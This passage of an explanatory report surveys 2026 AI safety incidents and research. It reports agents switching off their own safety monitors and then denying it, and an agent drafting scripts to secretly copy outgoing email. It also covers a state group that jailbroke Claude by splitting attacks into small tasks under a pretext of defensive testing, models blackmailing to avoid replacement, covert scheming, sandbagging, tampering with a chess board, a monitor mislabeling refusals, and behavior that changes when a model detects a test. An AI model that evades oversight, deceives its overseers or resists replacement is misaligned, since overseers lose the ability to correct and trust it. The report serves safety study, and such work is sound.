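In two of the later cases, agents disabled the safeguards themselves. On October 3, an OpenAI agent fixing a testing system was told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. It took this as permission to switch off the safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI could not yet say whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring.

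The difference matters for the repair, because an agent that overreads an instruction needs clearer instructions, while one that evades monitors needs monitors it can't reach. Monitors like that would work in both cases, so OpenAI can build them without first settling which one it faces. Either way, when a monitor raises no alerts, a developer now has to check that the monitor is running before concluding that nothing went wrong.

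In the case disclosed in November, an agent that had lost its record of earlier work in a context reset wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection (hidden instructions planted in text that a model reads), but is uncertain. The table lists the case as apparent restraint, which may give the agent too much credit. Unless OpenAI can explain why the agent didn't run the scripts, nobody can say whether it would hold back again.

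Anthropic's police tip and OpenAI's October cases both happened outside hacking exercises. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the harmless-sounding job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It submitted a form suggesting it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. A filter that catches one clumsy submission may not catch a plausible one. Anthropic responded by changing the model's training.

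### How far to trust the sample

The developers chose most of what is in the table, without a common rule. OpenAI introduced its own disclosure procedure in September. Any employee can flag a case. Simple cases should become public within six business days, those that need a minor investigation within 12, and complicated ones later. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if their managers overrule a disclosure. OpenAI released six incidents with the procedure, and the oldest dated from the previous October, which shows why the procedure was needed. The incidents included models that left instructions for their future selves to cover up cheating.

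Four of the 13 incidents became public through outsiders. Google confirmed its case after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, Meta after *The Information* reported it, and Transluce found the Canadian attempts. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the Medicare breach after a call with Sam Altman and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it. The portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, so the agent could not have taken personal records from it. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organizations that its agents may have affected, and few of those cases have a public account of what ended them.

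The search for incidents is imperfect too. Anthropic's first scan missed the January case, which staff found only while assembling transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude, which found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This was a serious effort, but one of Anthropic's monitors had already read Mythos 5's reasoning and concluded that nothing was wrong, so another AI reviewer could make the same mistake on an undiscovered case. Ranking the companies by their number of rows in the table would also be unfair, because Anthropic looked hardest.

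Anthropic's count of six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, can be falsely reassuring. The total covers several models and many exercises, and Anthropic's July post does not give the number of runs that combined a live connection with a task the model could not solve inside the exercise. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, though there were few runs and some had a faulty prompt. Neither rate shows how often a model would misbehave elsewhere, but AISI's is closer to what happens when a determined agent finds a way out.

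The sample is also biased in the other direction, because attempts that a sandbox blocked are probably missing from it, as they are from Bouke's audit. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted an average of 11.3 a day in the 30 days to August 7, according to Hindustan Times. The 13 cases are a small and unrepresentative selection by comparison, and the seven with unclear endings could shift the count of causes in either direction.

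## When limited capability, not a safeguard, kept a failure small

Of those 13 cases, only the attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada are known to have had little effect mainly because the agents lacked the ability to carry them out. Such failures are no evidence that the safeguards work. A system that can't cause harm is safe whatever its safeguards, but that reassurance doesn't extend to more capable systems.

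### The inability argument

Engineers in several industries defend a dangerous system with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer could use into four kinds and illustrates each with a reason why a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | Claim about the AI system | Why the diamond is safe |
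|---|---|---|
| Inability | It couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant |
| Control | It couldn't do so under the developer's restrictions | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but it reliably behaves as intended | The robber does not steal |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond |

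An infant can't steal a diamond even from an open vault, so the diamond's safety around an infant isn't evidence that the lock works. Similarly, when an AI system misbehaves but isn't capable of causing serious harm, the limited damage isn't evidence that its safeguards work.

To make an inability argument properly, a team of experts first lists the ways users or the system itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them. The team then designs safe proxy tasks that the system could do if it were capable of the dangerous ones. The developer trains the system on demonstrations of those tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and shows that it still fails. The developer must also argue that the system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the experts were about as inventive as real attackers would be. Because no team thinks of everything, Clymer and colleagues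 want the system to fail much easier versions of the tasks too, as a margin of safety.

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" rates the argument that an AI is too limited to cause a catastrophe as strong because developers can make it now and it can give high confidence. It rates the argument as weak for more powerful systems, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. The paper said in March 2024 that evaluations strongly suggested AI systems could not escape to an unmonitored server or support themselves on the internet. That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

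Growing capability also weakens the case for control. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that developers test their restrictions by having people attack them, then assume the AI model could do no better than those people. That assumption is hard to defend once the model matches human experts, so a safeguard that passed tests for one model may need new tests for the next.

A developer can deliberately limit what a model is able to do by removing dangerous material from its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for openly released models of proteins, though further training might restore what the filtering had removed. Such filtering is a safeguard because the developer put it in place beforehand and can test it. But when limited capability keeps a failure small, usually nobody planned that limit.

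### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its coding agent, for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group, labeled GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

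The group got past Claude's training against harmful requests by claiming to run defensive tests for security firms and dividing the attacks into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a company's data, and a person needed five to 20 minutes to approve what to steal.

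Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, roughly one target in seven was breached. Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

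The campaign's persistence eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. Over the next ten days, the company worked out how far the campaign extended, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities. The bans stopped those accounts from using Claude, but that alone doesn't explain why most of the targets were not breached. Claude's errors or the targets' own defenses may have protected them, or the bans may have interrupted attacks that would have succeeded. Anthropic does not publish when the campaign began or how many attacks were under way when the bans came, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these limited the harm.

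The bans also came too late for some victims. At one technology company, Claude had already copied data and created a hidden account for later use, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams. There may have been more intrusions than Anthropic confirmed, since it could see only what the group did through Claude.

Anthropic's monitoring deserves credit for finding a campaign that had got past the model's training, but it is doubtful that the same response would contain a better model. In a simulation that AISI reported in December 2026, a newer model typically took about 15 hours to take over a hardened company network. Ten days is long enough for 15 such attacks in a row, and the group was running its attacks in parallel. The comparison is rough, because nobody was defending the simulated network and Anthropic banned some accounts before the ten days were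 up. Anthropic has also improved its detection since then, but Claude's tendency to invent results gave it extra time that it can't expect to have again.

### How quickly a margin can go

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* report two sets of tests that show how fast models have gained abilities they recently lacked. OpenAI's rating of its own models, most recently in *Path to Astra* (2026), changed about as fast.

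| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps | About 16 steps on average for the best model before April 2026 | All 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, May 2026 |
| 11 AISI tasks related to self-replication (an AI copying itself to other computers) | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% success, summer 2025 |
| OpenAI's rating of its most capable model for hacking | High, February 2026 | Critical, September 2026 |

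These measures differ in how closely they reflect the real world. AISI's 32-step network was small and undefended, and the model started with access to it. The self-replication tasks were simplified, and AISI still thought in 2025 that models would be unlikely to succeed in copying themselves under real conditions. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on a new machine and stay there.

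OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, by its own judgment, seven months after it first treated a model as High. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In testing, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox using flaws it had discovered itself.

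An agent's inability to complete an attack can disappear suddenly, partly because an attack needs many steps to go right. If an agent has the same chance *p* of succeeding at each of 32 steps and can't retry, it completes the attack with probability *p*³². That is about 3% of the time at 90% per step, 19% at 95%, and 52% at 98%. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can often retry, so these figures are only illustrative. But an observer who counts completed attacks would see almost none until the agent was already good at every step. Claude's invented credentials in the GTG-1002 campaign were errors of this kind, and halving such errors could much more than double the number of successful attacks.

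The length of the tasks an agent can manage gives another way to estimate how long a margin will last. If that length doubles at a steady rate, then

time left = doubling time × log₂(length needed ÷ length now).

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. It also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes about 80% of the time. The 30-fold increase from 16 minutes to eight hours would take 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. In May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated at over eight hours, on every attempt.

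Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI timed few human experts on them. AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. Either way, a developer who had relied on the November estimate would have expected the margin to last about five times as long as it did.

AISI also overestimated the difficulty of one of its own tests. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network with strong security and no planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

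The network's defenses worked against GPT-5.6 Sol but failed against GPT-6 Astra, so Sol's failures don't count as safeguard successes. Whether a barrier holds depends on the attacker as well as the barrier, and a security manager who had seen only Sol's failures could have overestimated the defenses.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which Zero Energy was easier than a real target. The models' misuse safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' password protections. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against taking the result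 as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages and still failed.

### A biology trial that needs its date

The best evidence of limited capability outside hacking comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time.

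Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference could have been chance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

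So few people finished that the trial could not detect a moderate effect. Its margin of error on the main outcome is wide enough that AI could have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. But AI clearly did not turn most novices into competent virologists, as tests of knowledge alone might have suggested it would. AISI had found that novices using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with novices using only the internet, but writing a plan is evidently easier than carrying it out.

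The trial isn't evidence that safeguards work, because the models ran without their developers' safety classifiers. It measured only what the models could contribute. If someone had tried to make a virus with AI's help in 2025 and failed, the most likely explanation would have been that the work was difficult. A company would have needed other evidence to credit its classifiers.

The trial's date matters because developers can fix the weaknesses it found. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which hurt them most in assembling DNA. The last session was in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, so the models were already aging by the time it was published. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. The result therefore applies to novices working for eight weeks with mid-2025 models. It doesn't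 show that newer models would help more, but it gives little reason to assume that they wouldn't.

### Testing with safeguards off, then on

To tell whether a model lacked the ability to do harm or a safeguard stopped it, a developer can give the model the same dangerous task twice, once with the safeguards off and once with them on.

| Safeguards off | Safeguards on | What the developer can conclude |
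|---|---|---|
| Model fails | Model fails | The model can't do it, and the safeguards remain untested |
| Model succeeds | Model fails | The safeguards stopped it on this task |
| Model succeeds | Model succeeds | The safeguards don't work on this task |

If the runs are numerous enough to give reliable rates, the share of harmful successes that the safeguards prevent is

share prevented = 1 − (success rate with safeguards on ÷ success rate with safeguards off).

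If a model succeeds 40% of the time without safeguards and 2% of the time with them, the safeguards prevent 95% of successes. If it never succeeds without them, this percentage is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs without safeguards would still have 50 clean runs in a row about 60% of the time, so 50 clean runs with safeguards on are weak evidence that they work. For a model that succeeds 40% of the time without them, ten clean runs would happen by luck only 0.6% of the time. A safeguard's clean record is therefore much stronger evidence when the model is known to succeed often without it.

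This is why evaluators disable safeguards, as AISI did in its July test. These tests need strong isolation, because several of the 2026 intrusions by developers' own agents began during such tests. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet disconnected.

The developer should then repeat both tests with a stronger model. A model that fails with and without safeguards leaves open what the safeguards can do, and its successor may be the first to put them under any strain. AISI's September 2026 study of GPT-6 Astra gives half of such a comparison. AISI put models in a simulated security test, with the classifiers off, and recorded whether they attacked software outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code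 in software that other people use:

| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

GPT-5.5's zero could reflect either restraint or inability, so someone who had tested only that model might have concluded too quickly that OpenAI's models stay within bounds. Astra also engaged in some form of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the other two, which suggests that greater skill does not fully explain the difference. It often asked permission before attacking, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated that as approval. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack.

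OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after decoy targets in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI's and AISI's results may both be accurate, since OpenAI modeled its decoys on an incident it had already studied and AISI used a different situation. In both simulations, the model may also have behaved differently because it recognized that it was being tested.

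OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behavior, and they may well do so. To know how much of the 29.2% they would prevent, someone would have to rerun AISI's simulation with the classifiers on and publish the result. Astra's successor would need its own pair of tests, with the classifiers off and on, partly because a more capable model can sometimes communicate in an encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

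### When inability is a good reason

A developer could reply that this argument undervalues limited capability. If careful tests show that a model can't help anyone build a virus, that is a sound reason to release it, and in some ways a better one than a safeguard. Users can't persuade a model to use a skill it doesn't have, and the protection remains even if someone steals the model or the model has bad aims. For example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, doesn't need a monitor to keep it from causing a catastrophe.

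This reply is right about measured inability. But an episode that ended well doesn't establish inability, because a failed attack is one attempt by one user, with whatever tools and patience that user had. The GTG-1002 operators had no reason to find out how much Claude could have done at its best. Hong and colleagues decided beforehand what would count as success, gave participants eight weeks and compared them with a control group. Their result has a date and a defined population, so readers can also tell when it no longer applies.

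Keeping such a result current takes more than running the old test again:

- **Test every version.** AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview, with no new public name, completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. Developers also need to retest when users get new tools or can give the model more computing time.
- **Try hard to make the model succeed.** After two weeks of improving the software around one model, AISI raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup needed only about 13% as much computation to match the old one's performance.
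- **Check for misleading scores.** A model may deliberately underperform. AISI had not seen one do this unprompted by late 2025, but it had shown that models can when told to. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which can make a model look more capable than it is.
- **Keep harder tests in reserve.** AISI's longest tasks became too easy to measure the best models in May 2026, and Zero Energy took about as long to build as its models' abilities had been taking to double.

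The tests should also leave a margin. If a model can manage only tasks up to a quarter as long as the dangerous one, the margin is two doublings, or a little over nine months at AISI's February rate. The next models beat that rate, so a developer would be wiser to let the result expire with each new model than after a fixed period. Some limits do last longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra did much better than another model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither solved any in the hardest category, Elite.

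Finally, the developer has to be able to act when a test comes out badly. Clymer and colleagues recommend monitoring continuously after release and withdrawing approval as soon as new evidence undermines the original case. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model, so it would have to show before release that the model will stay incapable even after other people give it better tools and further training.

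## Laboratory demonstrations of misalignment and the fixes that follow

GPT-6 Astra may have left the decoys alone in OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face breach because it recognized the test. The same doubt applies to laboratory demonstrations of misalignment, in which researchers put a model in a fictional situation that tempts it to misbehave and record how often it does. After retraining the model, the developer often reports that the behavior is now rare or gone.

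Some people take a laboratory demonstration of misalignment as a warning that models will do the same once they have more freedom in the real world. Others think the scenario was too artificial to show much. Still others are reassured that testing finds problems in time, because the victims were fictional and the developer fixed the fault before anyone real got hurt. Their evidence is usually a drop in a test score, so its strength depends on why the score fell.

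### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known demonstration involved Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the account in the model's system card, the developer's report on how it tested the model. Researchers gave Opus 4 access to emails. Some implied that a new AI system would soon replace it, and others that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

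In June 2025, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers, each acting as an agent in a simulated company. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists blackmail and corporate espionage among the harmful actions that models chose to reach their assigned goals or preserve their autonomy. According to The Jerusalem Post, the misconduct was most likely when a model faced replacement or when its goals conflicted. Opus 4 had a blackmail rate of up to 96%. The scenario was built to draw out the behavior, so that rate is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office.

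Anthropic reported the fix in May 2026. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning it never blackmails in the test. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported that the company claimed to have fully removed the behavior from newer models.

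Anthropic thinks the fault came mainly from the text that models learn from first, which includes many stories about hostile AI. Its later safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, which was enough for a chatbot but not for an agent with tools. To find out what would work, its researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and gave them three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

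| Added training data | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of a model resisting temptations much like those in the tests | 15% |
| The same examples, rewritten so that the model also reasons about its values | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 3%, with one twenty-eighth as much data |

The last row is the most encouraging. In that training data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so an improvement on the blackmail test can't come from memorizing something like the test. The model trained on it also did best on a broader assessment that the training had not targeted.

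### Why a score can fall to zero

Suppose a model blackmailed people in most runs last year and does so in none this year. The retraining may have cured it, so that it no longer resorts to such methods anywhere. It may instead have learned only the test, in which case it will leave a compromised executive alone but may give in to a temptation of another kind. Or it may have learned to recognize tests and to behave well during them. The score is zero in all three cases, and repeating the test will not tell them apart. Other measurements can:

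| Why the score fell | Scenarios unlike the training | The old scenario, with recognition of the test suppressed | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is cured | Misbehavior stays rare | Stays rare | Stays rare |
| It learned only the test | Returns | Stays rare | Returns where the situation differs from the test |
| It recognizes tests | May stay rare, if it recognizes these too | Returns | Returns |

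Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios similar to its blackmail evaluation, and the model's blackmail rate on that evaluation came out near zero. The training carried over poorly to situations unlike those scenarios, where the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. On the blackmail score alone, the models would have looked equally good.

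New scenarios can't expose a model that recognizes them as tests too. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, can make a model behave differently than it does in use. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, the first model on its list of perfect scores, it declined to publish full results for an expanded version of the blackmail tests. In the system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that the model had shown "many clear examples of verbalized evaluation awareness" in all three families of scenario. Anthropic expected that the model also recognized the test in runs where it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent the model's behavior in real emergencies.

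The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If *s* is the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test, then

measured rate = *s* × (rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − *s*) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose a model recognizes the test in 95% of runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 7% of the others. Its overall misbehavior rate in testing would be 0.35%, and 100 runs would show no misbehavior about 70% of the time. Ten thousand runs would give a more precise estimate of that rate, but it would still be a twentieth of the rate to expect when there is no test to recognize.

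Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that when researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7%. Suppressing that activity may disturb other things in the model, so 7% isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would blackmail if it believed the scenario was real. But 7% is far below 96%, which suggests that Anthropic's training did more than teach the model to spot a test. The rise also means that the original zero was partly due to the model recognizing the test.

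### Training against scheming

A study published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, shows the same mixture. It studied scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers thought existing models were incapable of full schemes, so they counted *covert actions* such as lying, withholding information, and deliberately breaking rules or underperforming.

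The researchers then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason explicitly about a written set of rules before acting, including a ban on covert actions. Across 26 kinds of test, most of them unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The drop across such varied tests shows that the models had learned more than how to handle a single scenario.

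The training also made the models write more often that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed these remarks from the models' written reasoning and less frequent when they added some. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from the models recognizing tests. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* adds that such awareness can suppress visible scheming without changing the model's aims.

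Behavior in real use would be the best check. *OpenAI and Apollo Research Find Scheming Across Leading AI Models*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the training reduced deception only by about half in scenarios representing actual ChatGPT conversations. If that is right, the improvement in the laboratory was about 15 times larger than the one customers would have seen. However, the two figures may not measure quite the same behavior, and deception in ordinary conversation may be harder to train away for reasons unrelated to tests.

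Some faults also survive training but stay hidden. In Anthropic's 2024 sleeper agents study, researchers planted bad behavior that appeared only after a trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove it. In the 2025 study, researchers gave a model the hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor. The anti-scheming training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought it back.

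A repair also may not last. When the researchers continued training a repaired model purely for performance, its covert actions increased again. More hopefully, Anthropic found that its better-aligned versions of a small model remained better aligned than the others through further training. But that training was meant to make the model harmless, so it did not test what happens when a developer then trains for ability alone, as companies do to improve their products.

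### Ten failures and an automated repair crew

By August 2026, researchers could hand much of the repair work to AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and power seeking. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behavior.

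The score shows how far a method closes the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result on each benchmark, or standard test:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks for each fault. The researchers combined the shares of the gaps closed using a geometric mean, which is pulled down sharply by a low share on any one benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero.

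This design directly addresses the risk that a model learns only to pass the test. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held up in multi-turn conversations with an AI auditor called Petri and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The result did not generalize when the agents optimized a single benchmark. Anthropic's trouble with training on near copies of its blackmail test looks like the same problem.

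Some of the mitigation was only partial. In two single runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Most of the target models were very small by current standards. In a trial closer to industrial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 training examples. The repaired model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. In that trial, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognize a test. They did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

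The researchers caught agents breaking the rules on 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the monitor that caught them was itself Opus 4.8, and Lynch and colleagues have found a circumstance in which that model is a poor judge.

In one experiment, various models read transcripts in which a Claude model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and were asked only whether it had complied. When told that the label "non-compliant" would be used to train such refusals away, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the stated consequence was reversed, it did so in 3.3%. A stricter definition of compliance raised its accuracy to 92.2%. Detecting cheating involves no such conflict of values, so the result does not discredit Chen and colleagues' count, but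 it does show that an automated check on a fix needs checking too.

A larger limitation is that the agents can repair only faults that somebody has already learned to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't address a new or rare fault that has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a related outcome, in which neither people nor agents notice errors in automated research, and a developer becomes confident that it has aligned a model when it hasn't.

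### Are the scenarios too contrived?

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) argue that much of this research shows less than researchers claim. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Ape researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird," but they did not ask how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the animal.

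Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, including a reliance on striking anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. They write that the scenario in the blackmail study, according to its supplementary material, ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. A model that chooses blackmail under those conditions may be following the story to the ending its writers prepared. The result shows that the model *can* produce such behavior but reveals little about its tendency to do so. They also suspect that the behavior seems alarming largely because of the cover story. A model that has to recommend one dessert and is then told that another is better might waver in the same way as a model with conflicting instructions about shutting down, but nobody would call the dessert case an existential threat.

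This criticism is largely right about rates. Lynch and colleagues accept much of it in their follow-up, for which they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some. They warn readers not to rank models by the results. In 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it had objected to, while ten other models never did so secretly in 200 runs. Gemini suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs and behaved no better in those. Evaluation awareness therefore doesn't always make a model look better, and a model that recognizes a story about a treacherous AI might play the part.

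The researchers have a good reply on other points. The labeling experiment had the control condition that Summerfield and colleagues wanted, since the transcripts stayed the same and only one sentence about the consequences changed. Models can also misbehave when nobody has scripted it. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which an experimental Anthropic model, trained on real coding environments, began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do either.

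The feature of the blackmail scenario that seemed most artificial was that the model had no legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI's agents have since faced the same situation in ordinary work, on ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved and that nobody had designed as a trap.

If the blackmail scenario was too artificial for a 96% rate to be alarming, it was also too artificial for a later rate of zero to be very reassuring. Someone can consistently dismiss both results or take both seriously, but anyone who dismisses the first and is reassured by the second has to assume that the test became informative at about the time models began to pass it.

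### Did the real incidents of 2026 resemble the demonstrations?

The blackmail study was about an agent that turns on its employer to save itself or its goal. Few of the real cases looked like that. Lynch and colleagues describe the closest one, in which a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. The OpenAI agent removed its own monitor and then denied it, which would have counted as a covert action in the anti-scheming study.

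Most of the other agents were trying too hard to finish what someone had asked them to do. In its September assessment, Anthropic attributed its models' intrusions to recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. A less dramatic demonstration had come closer to this behavior. In a study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers had models play chess against a powerful program. Some models rewrote the position on the board instead of playing on, especially when told that they could not win by normal play. OpenAI's o3 tried this in 74% of games.

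Pre-release testing had found both faults but had not shown how serious they were. Earlier system cards described milder versions, such as Claude Mythos Preview searching for other people's credentials. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but added that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. That caveat was a better guide to what Mythos 5 did in the following months than any blackmail score. Anthropic admits that its audits gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that couldn't be solved within the rules.

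An outside assessment offered no clearer signal. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 9, 2026, finding that GPT-5.6 Sol did not pose a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. Two days later, agents running on that model and another broke into Hugging Face. The breach does not refute the finding, which was relative and concerned a different danger. But a reader who took it as a general assurance about the model would have been badly misled.

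Anthropic has since added the missing kind of exercise to its tests. In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the test doesn't show whether they would stop if the target were real.

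## Jailbreaks that were caught, and those that were not seen

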